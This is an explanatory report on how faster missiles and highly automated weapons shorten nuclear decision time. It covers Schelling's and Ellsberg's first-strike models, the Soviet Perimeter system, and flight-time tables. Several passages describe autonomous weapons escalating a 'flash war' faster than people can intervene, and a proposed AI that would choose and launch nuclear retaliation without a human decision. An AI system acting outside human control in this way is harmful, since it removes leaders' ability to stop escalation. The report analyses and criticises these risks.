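# Shorter warning and decision times in crises with highly automated weapons, and sudden shifts in the perceived balance of power

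## Warning time, decision time and the balance of power

Warning time is the interval between the detection of a possible attack and its arrival. Decision time is the part of that interval left for a country's leaders after accounting for the time needed for detection, assessment, communication and carrying out an order. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built missiles that could reach another continent in about half an hour, and both had to plan for the possibility that a leader might have only minutes to judge whether a nuclear attack was real. Governments have since added faster missiles, weapons that select their own targets, and software that sorts intelligence and suggests what to strike.

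Two claims about newer weapons recur in the literature. The first is that faster and more highly automated weapons shorten decision time. A highly automated weapon is a weapon or network of weapons in which machines do most of the work of detecting, selecting or engaging targets, while people approve, supervise or are absent. The second is that a state that openly deploys an advanced weapon may abruptly convince a rival that the balance of power has shifted or is about to, and so push the rival to act early. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue for versions of both in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. They argue that many new technologies shorten timelines in a crisis, and that states that cannot tell what a rival's technology will do have an incentive to adopt riskier nuclear doctrines. They also list ways the same technologies could help. For example, satellites could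 let governments follow a crisis for longer before they must act.

### From the sensor to the order

Most public information about how an alarm could lead to a nuclear order concerns the United States. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket launch and ground radars track objects in flight, but neither gives a clean signal. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference among the background noise that sensors must distinguish from a launch. Operators can reduce false reports by accepting a greater risk of missing a real launch, but they cannot eliminate false reports entirely.

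Analysts then use the location and direction of the launch to work out whether it threatens anyone, and they look for confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, typically a radar to back up an infrared satellite. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) calls this rule dual phenomenology. It guards against a fault in one type of sensor, but it adds delay because a radar cannot detect a missile until the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon.

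Hayes found that the 2011 instruction has looser rules for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, allowing more false reports in return for speed. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war the site commander may reduce this to one. The instruction may no longer be in force, but it is a documented case of short flight times leading a military to reduce its own checks when a mistake could do the most harm.

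If an alarm survives assessment, officials confer. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes this stage. Congress ordered the study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Advisers usually confer among themselves first, and many alarms end there. Only the most serious reach the president, who alone can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. If the president orders a strike, staff put the order into an authenticated, encrypted message. Command posts, aircraft and radio transmitters relay it to missile, submarine and bomber crews, who carry it out.

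Decision time is therefore a remainder:

decision time = warning time − (confirming the detection + assessment + communication + carrying out the order)

A small loss of warning time can matter a lot because decision time is only what remains after the other stages. The Japan Times (2017) described an attack in which Russian missiles would land within 30 minutes, and cited an estimate by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and Princeton specialist on nuclear disarmament, that the president would have at most 10 minutes to decide. At the upper limit of both figures, a weapon that arrived 10 minutes sooner would cut warning time by a third and leave no time to decide, unless the other stages also became faster.

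Automation can speed up those stages. Software that combines satellite and radar data in seconds leaves people more time to decide, so whether automation shortens or lengthens decision time depends on which side automates which stage. The possible gain from better sensors looks small, though. Chambers and colleagues judge that in a large-scale missile attack even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit.

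They also object to the idea that decisions run in a straight line from alarm to launch. Leaders can move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, and they can always wait or decline to use nuclear weapons. This is a fair correction, but going back and forth takes time, and the less time leaders have, the closer the process comes to a straight line. They add that many deadlines have nothing to do with missiles in flight. After a limited nuclear strike in a regional war, a president might feel bound to respond within hours or days, before the enemy reinforced its position. Intelligence that North Korea was about to disperse its mobile launchers could create a similar deadline. In such cases, the time pressure comes from what leaders think they will lose by waiting.

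### Launching early and striking first

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack and before any warhead lands. The option exists mainly because governments cannot move missiles in silos out of danger. American officials generally use "launch under attack" to mean the same thing, while Trinkunas and Lin use it to mean waiting to launch until warheads have verifiably hit.

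Launch on warning makes decision time critical, because the missiles can't be used if the decision comes too late. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) wrote that a president deciding in haste might fail to respond to a real attack or might respond to a false one. Government officials had the same worry decades ago. In a declassified critique from the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), they accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but argued that, as a matter of policy, he should not have to.

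A state can escape much of this pressure if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines on patrol are the usual example, since an attacker cannot easily find them. Chambers and colleagues conclude that the American force is survivable enough to leave little pressure to fire the silo missiles in most circumstances, and they note that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. But Blair (2020) argues in *Loose Cannons* that retaliation depends on a vulnerable command system, so submarines that survive are of little use if nobody can send them an order. They disagree less about the weapons than about whether the president and the communications network would survive the first strike. Chambers and colleagues concede that a president who doubted this might feel pressure to order strikes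 early.

Where second-strike forces look vulnerable, a crisis can become unstable, meaning that each side gains from striking first if it thinks war is likely. A government that does not want a war may still strike first if it suspects that the other is about to. Some analysts deny that the ability to launch quickly creates this danger by itself. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), they argue that the US president already has options to delay a response and wait for more information. Chambers and colleagues add that an attacker who cannot count on catching the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack.

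People often use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" interchangeably, but they describe different decisions. A state launches a pre-emptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack. According to the National Security Archive, for example, early American nuclear commanders assumed that if they were warned of an impending Soviet attack, they should quickly send bombers against Soviet nuclear and command targets, and the war plan that President Eisenhower approved in 1960 included pre-emptive options. A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to worsen. Its planners need no sign of an imminent attack and may have months or years to decide. A preventive war can therefore begin even when every sensor is working, and short decision time is mainly a danger for pre-emption, where a false alarm can be fatal.

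### Degrees of human control

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when a person approves each attack, "on the loop" when a person supervises a weapon that attacks on its own unless stopped, and "out of the loop" when a person plays no part after switching the weapon on. The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Usage is looser outside the Pentagon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that the term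 has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower categories.

Lack of time is one of the main reasons for giving machines more control. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than human beings to defend crewed bases and platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A missile about to hit a ship may leave no time to ask permission. But lack of time also weakens supervision, because an operator with two seconds to override a weapon has little chance of stopping it. If both sides in a confrontation relied on such weapons, this could lead to a flash war, in which automated systems react to each other and escalate faster than people can intervene.

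Other AI systems only advise, and a person decides whether to launch. Saltini and colleagues describe software of this kind in American command centres that assesses threats, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces and presents options to leaders. The weakness of this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A tight deadline gives people less opportunity to check.

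Analysts disagree about how far modern AI has entered nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once headed the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration had already begun. They cite projects that OpenAI and Anthropic run with American nuclear weapons laboratories, but those projects concern research and safety testing and are weak evidence about command systems. They also cite stronger evidence, the testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who called AI central to modernising the nuclear command network while reserving decisions on nuclear use for people. The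 two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Shanahan considers it all but certain that AI will enter neighbouring systems, such as intelligence and surveillance, whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers.

### The actual and the perceived balance

The actual balance of power is what each side's forces could achieve against the other, and the perceived balance is what leaders believe about it. Leaders can act only on their beliefs, and nobody can measure the actual balance with confidence without a war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how far the two can differ. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that overconfidence may have led Russian leaders to expect a very quick victory, which strong Ukrainian resistance prevented.

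The actual balance of power usually changes slowly, as states design, build and learn to use weapons, but beliefs about it can change in a day, when a rival parades a weapon, tests it or uses it in combat. Even a weapon that works badly can alarm a state that is behind in a military technology or believes it is. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. Governments still have good reasons to show their weapons, since a weapon can't deter rivals who don't know about it. But a display that persuades one rival to keep the peace can convince another that time is running out.

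A perceived shift in the balance of power can shorten decision time. Suppose a state relies on submarines and mobile launchers, and then comes to believe that a rival can track them with AI. Even if missiles are no faster, the state can no longer count on absorbing an attack and retaliating later, so it has reason to decide quickly. Trinkunas and Lin expect such states to consider launch on warning, or to give commanders in the field advance authority to fire. Conversely, a faster missile can convince the state it threatens that the balance has shifted. Neither effect is automatic. Trinkunas and Lin point out that a defender could feed false data to the rival's surveillance network, so that the rival never becomes sure enough to strike.

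### Why the evidence is indirect

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody has observed a leader deciding on a full-scale response to a real nuclear attack. Much of the other evidence is secret. The study by Chambers and colleagues has a classified annex. Its public part draws on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and Chambers and colleagues call many of their conclusions subjective. Hayes had to work from a partly redacted document that was seven years old when the government released it, and he found no current public count of how many events American warning centres detect and dismiss each day. Shanahan judges that simulation cannot make up for the missing evidence, because no existing model captures the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

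Researchers have had to study the two claims indirectly. Theorists model first-strike incentives and bargaining between rising and declining powers. These models can show what would follow from certain assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Physicists and engineers calculate how long missiles take to arrive and when sensors can detect them. Records of false alarms show what real operators did under pressure, but only in cases that ended without war. Combat use of automated weapons provides evidence from real targets and real errors, almost all of it below the nuclear level. Experiments that place people and language models in simulated crises can vary the time available but cannot reproduce the stakes. For the claim about perceptions, historians and political scientists can study how governments reacted when a rival unveiled a new weapon, but the weapon is rarely the only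 thing that has changed.

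## Why short decision times could cause a war: the theoretical arguments

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asked whether fear of each other could drive two rational governments into a war that neither wanted, even if both understood their situation. Schelling (1980) develops the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, starting with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar wants to leave, and the householder wants to let him. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each may suspect that the other has the same fear. Either could therefore shoot in self-defence, even though the other would only have shot for the same reason.

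### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling first tested the idea with a simple game. He gave each side a value of 1 for peace, the best outcome for both, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a war in which both attack at once, and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. He then added a known chance that each side would attack anyway, because of irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. Both sides wait if that chance is below 50 per cent and attack if it is above. At 20 per cent, for example, waiting is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking 0.4, while at 80 per cent waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1.

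In this game, fears do not build on each other. Below 50 per cent, each government can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defence, so neither has anything more to fear. Above 50 per cent, the known danger is enough to start a war, even if neither side tries to guess what the other thinks. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the two sides move in turn.

The spiral appears when a government responds to danger by becoming somewhat more likely to attack. Nervous people with guns respond this way, and so can a committee whose members have different thresholds for attacking, if the result depends partly on who attends. Schelling's most important case is a rational government with an imperfect warning system. Its operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and reducing one error usually means accepting more of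 the other. When the danger of attack rises, the government has good reason to respond on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has reason to require less evidence too, so both end up less safe even though each makes the best choice it can.

Short decision time makes this trade-off worse. With only a few minutes, operators may be unable to wait for a second sensor and may have to choose which error to risk.

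### When striking first pays

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how likely an attack must seem before a government prefers to strike first. The simplified version of his model below measures every loss relative to peace. Striking first brings a loss of *a*, mainly because the rival retaliates. Waiting and being struck brings a loss of *b*. The government puts the probability that the rival will attack at *p*.

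cost of striking first = a

expected cost of waiting = p × b

Striking first pays when p × b is greater than a, or:

**p > a/b**

Suppose that *b* is 100. If the rival could retaliate heavily even after a surprise attack, the loss from striking first might be 90. The threshold is then 90/100, or 0.9, so the government would prefer to strike only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of an attack. If a first strike could destroy much of the rival's force, the loss might fall to 50. The threshold would then be 0.5, and a government that thought an attack slightly more likely than not would prefer to strike. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. He warned that when it is low, an attack can look rational even on the ambiguous evidence that every warning system sometimes produces.

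Time affects both costs, although it does not appear in the formula. If one state fields missiles that could destroy its rival's forces before the rival could launch them, the first state's *a* falls because it would face less retaliation. The rival's *b* rises because being struck would now be worse. If the rival's *a* is 90 and its *b* rises from 100 to 120, its threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.75. Both states now need less evidence to justify an attack, although only one has a new weapon.

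Ellsberg gave the example of American plans at the time to put missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have been slow to launch, and Soviet forces could have destroyed them without warning, so they would have added little to America's ability to retaliate. But they would have been useful in an American first strike. Ellsberg concluded that they would lower the critical risk for both countries and might make a Soviet attack more likely, even though they were meant to deter one.

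In Schelling's spiral, each side's fear can raise the other's *p*. Suppose each government starts with a 0.3 chance of attacking, and fear of its rival makes it relax its standards of evidence, which adds half of the rival's current chance to that 0.3. Each side's chance rises to 0.45 in the next round, then to 0.525, and eventually settles at 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, a deliberate attack becomes worthwhile once the chance reaches 0.525. If the threshold is 0.9, neither side ever has a motive for a pre-emptive strike, but a large risk of an accidental one remains. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured how strongly real governments react to each other's fear.

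Governments may not always react this way. Schelling noted that if a rival gets better at detecting an attack, attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences, so a government may become more careful. Ellsberg made the related point that the worse striking looks compared with waiting, the more trouble leaders will take to prevent accidents, false alarms and unauthorised launches.

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, used the same comparison of costs to judge whole nuclear forces. They considered a crisis stable only if neither superpower believed the other had a motive to strike first, and they regarded this as a more demanding test than deterrence.

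The a/b model is highly simplified. It gives a government only two choices, although real leaders can also negotiate, disperse their forces or put them on alert. It treats *p* as a single number, although advisers may disagree widely about it. Ellsberg described his framework as a machine for asking useful questions and said it could not supply the answers.

### How a state can respond to short warning

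Launch on warning is one response. In the model, it makes striking first worse for a rival, but it also gives the rival more reason to fear a false alarm.

Leaders can also settle the matter in advance by delegating authority to fire to commanders in the field, or by letting a machine transmit the order under certain conditions. An enemy then can't prevent retaliation just by killing the leaders or cutting their communications, but the leaders lose some control over whether a nuclear war begins. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the pace of conventional fighting could push states toward such measures even if nuclear missiles get no faster. He thinks governments might adopt launch on warning or delegate authority to launch if they fear losing a conventional war before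 they have had time to think about nuclear weapons.

A state can also make its forces harder to destroy, so that waiting is less risky. Schelling argued that if each side were confident that its own forces would survive an attack and that it could not destroy the other's, neither would be strongly tempted to strike first, and both would have less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. In the magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flashed. He also thought that counting weapons was a poor guide to strength, since 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

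Ellsberg's examples of survivable weapons included missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and missiles in hardened shelters or on mobile launchers. He added the condition that these weapons should not greatly improve their owner's ability to strike first. A highly accurate missile on a submarine could be safe from attack and still threaten the other side's silos. It would then raise its owner's threshold for striking first but lower the other side's.

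Survivable forces are the best of these responses in theory, because they reduce the pressure to act and do not make a false alarm more dangerous. But they are slow and expensive to build, and surviving weapons still need someone to order their use, a problem Soviet planners tried to solve with a system called Perimeter.

### Perimeter and the proposal for an American system

Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Horowitz summarises what most accounts have in common. If the system detected a nuclear attack, it notified the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military command, and checked for a response. If none came, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that passed on the order to strike the United States.

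Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz describes a sequence in which it could react to an attack by itself, but the journalist David Hoffman wrote that it became fast and automatic once the leadership had given an order. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who held a senior post in Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it.

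The main dispute about Perimeter is who made the last human decision. If local commanders could refuse to fire, the system moved the decision from Moscow to people who had survived the attack. If they only carried out an order sent by a machine, a sensor fault combined with a communications failure could have started a nuclear war. In either case, a cautious leader who trusted that retaliation would happen after his death had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

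In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists who taught military officers nuclear strategy and command, suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president with six minutes at most. They also considered three alternatives, each of which they thought had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to, or station weapons close to its rivals so that they had equally little warning.

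Under Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct American forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI had failed many times and that programs learned the board game Go by playing it over and over, which nobody can do with nuclear war. They said they cared less about this solution than about getting the United States to face the problem.

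The proposed American system would have been more dangerous than Perimeter in one important way, because it would have acted on its own assessment of incoming weapons before any of them landed. In most accounts, Perimeter acted only if an attack seemed to have happened and the General Staff did not answer. The American system would have had no similar second condition to guard against a false alarm.

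Horowitz's criticisms of AI in early warning apply here too. Developers would have to train the system largely on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. An enemy might hack it or feed it false signals. And if it replaced the officers on watch, nobody would be there to judge a warning false, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a computer reported an American attack. Deciding on responses in advance is also difficult. Schelling argued that no government has a firm plan for every important contingency, even among those it can foresee, partly because many people with different judgements take part in a decision.

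Lowther and McGiffin objected to relying on survivable forces mainly because the country would have to absorb a first strike, with enormous loss of life and possibly the death of its leaders. Automated retaliation would not stop the incoming warheads either, so it could save lives only by deterring the attack. Survivable forces can do that without the same risk of accidental war. Their argument about command is stronger, since an attack might leave nobody able to give the order to retaliate. That is a reason to protect leaders and communications, but it does not require a machine that can launch before the first explosion.

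The American government has not adopted the idea. According to Horowitz, it promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, is closely associated with the theory of flash war. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, who have both campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons, set out a detailed version in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017).

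One scenario is a severe crisis in which two states have placed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. A swarm that waits for a human decision may lose to one that does not. Each state therefore has a strong reason to let its software respond within a fraction of a second, perhaps by attacking before its own swarm is destroyed. The software might then mistake glinting sunlight for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden movement by the other side. If one swarm fires because of such an error, the other fires back, and the exchange grows before any officer understands what has happened.

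Testing can't rule this out, because a state can't test how its software will interact with an enemy's secret software in a real crisis. Altmann and Sauer conclude that the combined behaviour of two fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable.

Their main analogy is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and high-speed computer trading played an essential part. Automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading and prevented a further slide. Another of their examples is from 2011, when two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

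The analogy describes well how the trouble starts. In both cases, competing organisations write their software separately, keep it secret and gain from being fast. The programs may together produce a result that none of their designers wanted, even if each works as intended.

The comparison with the flash crash is less convincing about how far a clash would escalate. Trading programs can exchange orders thousands of times without using anything up, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition. A clash between swarms would therefore slow down or end sooner than an electronic exchange. The war could continue after that only if people or other automated systems kept it going. The flash crash is also not evidence that a fight between drones would lead to a nuclear launch, which in most known systems still needs a human order.

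In other ways, a war would be worse than the stock market crash. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Altmann and Sauer stress that a stock exchange has an authority above the traders that can stop everyone at once, while rival states have no authority above them. Each state could build a pause into its own weapons, but it would worry that the other side had not.

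Altmann and Sauer limit their argument about the spiral to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. They also note that armed forces have their own reasons for keeping people involved, including the danger that fast, fully autonomous weapons would attack friendly forces.

Altmann and Sauer also worry that swarms would make attacking first more attractive, even without an accident. Swarms could be cheap, could keep soldiers out of danger and might overwhelm a defence by attacking from many directions. Small drones might also damage the antennas and sensors of a nuclear command system, or kill political leaders. Even if an attacker had little confidence in such a strike, Altmann and Sauer expect that the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. In Ellsberg's terms, swarms would make the outcome of striking first less bad for the attacker. This seems a more likely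 route from autonomous weapons to nuclear danger than an accident, because leaders' fears for their forces could create the danger without a drone battle escalating by itself.

### Counter-arguments

One reply is that missiles still need minutes to reach another continent, even if software may select a target in milliseconds, and a government with survivable forces can wait until after they land to decide how to respond. This is a good answer to the fear that a nuclear war could begin and end at the speed of a computer, as long as no state automates its launch decision. It does little to address the fear of a local flash war, because two swarms of automated weapons a few kilometres apart could do great damage before anyone in a capital heard about it.

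This reply does not refute Horowitz's point about conventional war either, because a government that was losing quickly could still feel rushed. But he argues that losing quickly would not necessarily undermine deterrence, since nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat and for decisions made under stress. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on the conventional forces could then put the nuclear ones at risk.

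Another reply is that AI could give leaders more time. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch sooner would restore some of the minutes lost to faster missiles. Leaders could then rely less on snap judgement, and might be less likely to strike in response to a false warning. This is a sound point, but the gain would be small at best if Chambers and colleagues are right that even perfect detection would add little. In Schelling's model, a better warning system usually helps, but in some cases it changes the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms so that governments accept more false alarms than before.

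The gain also depends on whether people trust the software the right amount. Horowitz expects trust to pass through three stages. At first, people overrate a new technology and fail to catch its errors. Later, after disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. Their expectations match its real performance only after they gain experience with it. If he is right, AI could shorten effective decision time at one stage and lengthen it at another. The reply does not apply to flash war, where the danger comes from how fast machines act and better assessments would reach leaders too late.

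Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would hand over so much control. They want weapons that work, and they test them. Leaders also dislike giving up the power to decide whether a conflict escalates. These reasons make an American version of Lowther and McGiffin's system unlikely in normal times. They apply less well to a state that believes an enemy could destroy its leadership in minutes, because it may have to choose between an automated launch and no retaliation.

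Michael C. Horowitz has studied the subject for years, including in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. In a talk described on the page *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* from GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, he concentrated on how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. His 2026 article predicts that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

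Some evidence fits this argument. Russia, which sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The American general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation more tempting than states with safer forces. But he also argues that authoritarian leaders may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers, and Russia and North Korea fit that explanation just as well. He accepts that the evidence is not yet enough to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

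If the prediction is correct, the original argument applies mainly to states without secure forces. Short decision times would matter a great deal to those states but little to states with secure forces. AI could also make a state's forces less secure if better surveillance exposed its mobile launchers and submarines.

Horowitz thinks it will be difficult to find and destroy a country's mobile launchers and submarines. To destroy the launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once, send their locations to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and watching even the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors. Although these obstacles protect the submarines and launchers, they reassure a government only if it knows about them and believes they will last.

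## How much time missiles leave: flight and detection calculations

Launch on warning, delegated authority and automated retaliation are all ways to cope with having too few minutes to respond to an attack, and analysts can estimate how many minutes there are. A new weapon can reduce that time by flying for less time or by escaping detection for longer. It can also make the time less useful without shortening it, if officers see the weapon coming but cannot tell where it will land or what it carries.

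### A missile from another continent

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable. It assumes a large Russian missile attack and a president who wants to fire the American silo missiles before they are destroyed.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket plumes |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the data and report how confident they are |
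| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers to a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president authenticates the choice with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare the missiles |
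| 22–27 | The silo missiles leave, over about five minutes |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

In this timetable, the president has seven minutes to deliberate. If the first warheads landed at minute 30 instead of 27, the president could deliberate until minute 20. That would allow ten minutes, the figure newspapers have often cited from Blair.

Other published figures run from two minutes to twelve, but the estimates are less independent than they look. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis has published figures at both ends of the range. His *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allowed the president two or three minutes at best. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, which he wrote with Brown, gave a maximum of twelve, a figure taken from a 2012 report by Global Zero, the disarmament group that Blair helped to found.

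Much of the variation in these estimates probably comes from differences in what people count. A president who waits for radar data before starting to deliberate has two to seven minutes in Blair's timetable, while one who is content to launch only the first silo missiles could take twelve to fifteen. Estimates for the later stages differ less. A 1975 RAND Corporation report, published by the National Security Archive, put the time from a president's decision to Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. Blair, writing more than forty years later, has the first missiles leaving their silos five minutes after the decision.

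Flight time is uncertain for some attackers. The Independent's *Donald Trump would have '10 minutes to react'* reported two estimates for a North Korean missile aimed at Washington. The German rocket analyst Markus Schiller estimated no more than 30 minutes, and the American physicist David Wright estimated 38 to 39. The estimates differ by at least eight minutes, which is longer than the seven minutes the president would have.

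The timetable also limits how much time faster software could save. Warning teams take only about three minutes between detection and their first report. Reaching the president, connecting the advisers and giving the briefing takes another six minutes, and people do this work by telephone.

A president would have seven minutes to save the silo missiles, but longer to decide whether to retaliate at all. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers reach their firing points eight to twelve hours after the attack began. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* likewise argues that a president is not limited to using the silo missiles or losing them.

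### A submarine close to the coast

A missile fired from a submarine can start much nearer to its target and take a shorter path. A ballistic missile travels furthest on a given amount of fuel by climbing high above the atmosphere and falling back in an arc. If the target is closer than the missile's maximum range, the missile can use its spare energy to fly a lower, flatter path, called a depressed trajectory.

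In *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated flight times for the American Trident II, a submarine-launched missile. With a full load, it takes about 29 minutes to travel 7,400 km, about as long as a missile from a silo in Russia. It takes 12.5 minutes to travel 1,850 km on the standard path, but just over 7 minutes on low paths that peak at altitudes of 60 to 150 km. Low paths of 3,000 km take 9 to 10.5 minutes. With only one warhead, the missile can travel 1,850 km on a low path in 6 minutes.

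Blair's stages take ten minutes before the president can start to deliberate. After a decision they take another five minutes until the first silo missiles leave, or ten until the last ones do. Subtracting these from the flight times gives the following remainders:

| Attack | Flight time | Left if the first silo missiles must escape | Left if all must escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 27–30 min | 12–15 min | 7–10 min |
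| Submarine missile, 1,850 km, standard path | 12.5 min | None (2.5 min short) | None (7.5 min short) |
| Submarine missile, 3,000 km, low path | 9–10 min | None (5–6 min short) | None (10–11 min short) |
| Submarine missile, 1,850 km, low path | 7 min | None (8 min short) | None (13 min short) |

Officers would presumably hurry, and Gronlund and Wright cite an estimate that the United States could fire its silo missiles about ten minutes after a submarine launch, but only with no time spent deciding and probably without confirmation from radar. Even then, a missile on the standard path from 1,850 km would leave two and a half minutes for a decision, and one on the low path would leave none. A low-path missile aimed at Washington would arrive while staff were still connecting advisers to the call.

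Even where the table shows a shortfall, the silo missiles would not necessarily be lost, because low paths are inaccurate. Gronlund and Wright put the error along the line of flight at roughly 130 metres for a full-range shot on the standard path, and at 0.8 to more than 7 km for low-path shots at a range of 1,850 km. A nuclear explosion several kilometres away can wreck a parked bomber, but destroying a hardened silo takes a far closer hit. Gronlund and Wright concluded that achieving this on a low path would require a manoeuvring warhead, and they proposed banning such warheads and restricting low-path test flights. So with the missiles of 1992, an attack that left no decision time mainly threatened bombers, command posts and leaders, and was badly suited to destroying silo missiles, the weapons that make a quick decision seem necessary.

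Gronlund and Wright also doubted that either country could disarm the other in this way, since missile submarines at sea would survive. They worried more that a threatened government might prepare by adopting launch on warning or setting its leaders shorter deadlines in a crisis. There was already some evidence of that reaction. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and silo missiles, described firing on warning as "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles that might strike the silos.

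The calculations establish what the missiles could do on low paths, but the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet commanders were unlikely to use submarine missiles this way. It expected them to use standard trajectories, which have longer flight times.

### Do hypersonic gliders shorten warning?

Decades ago, a submarine missile on a low path could already leave nearly the same six minutes that Lowther and McGiffin feared, so that figure alone is not evidence of anything new. Hypersonic weapons could still make matters worse, and many officials and journalists have written that they will.

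Most of the argument concerns the hypersonic glide vehicle, which carries a warhead. After a rocket releases it, it glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Warheads on ordinary long-range missiles also exceed that speed, so speed alone doesn't distinguish a glider. A glider follows a flatter, shorter route than those warheads, but air resistance slows it for most of the journey.

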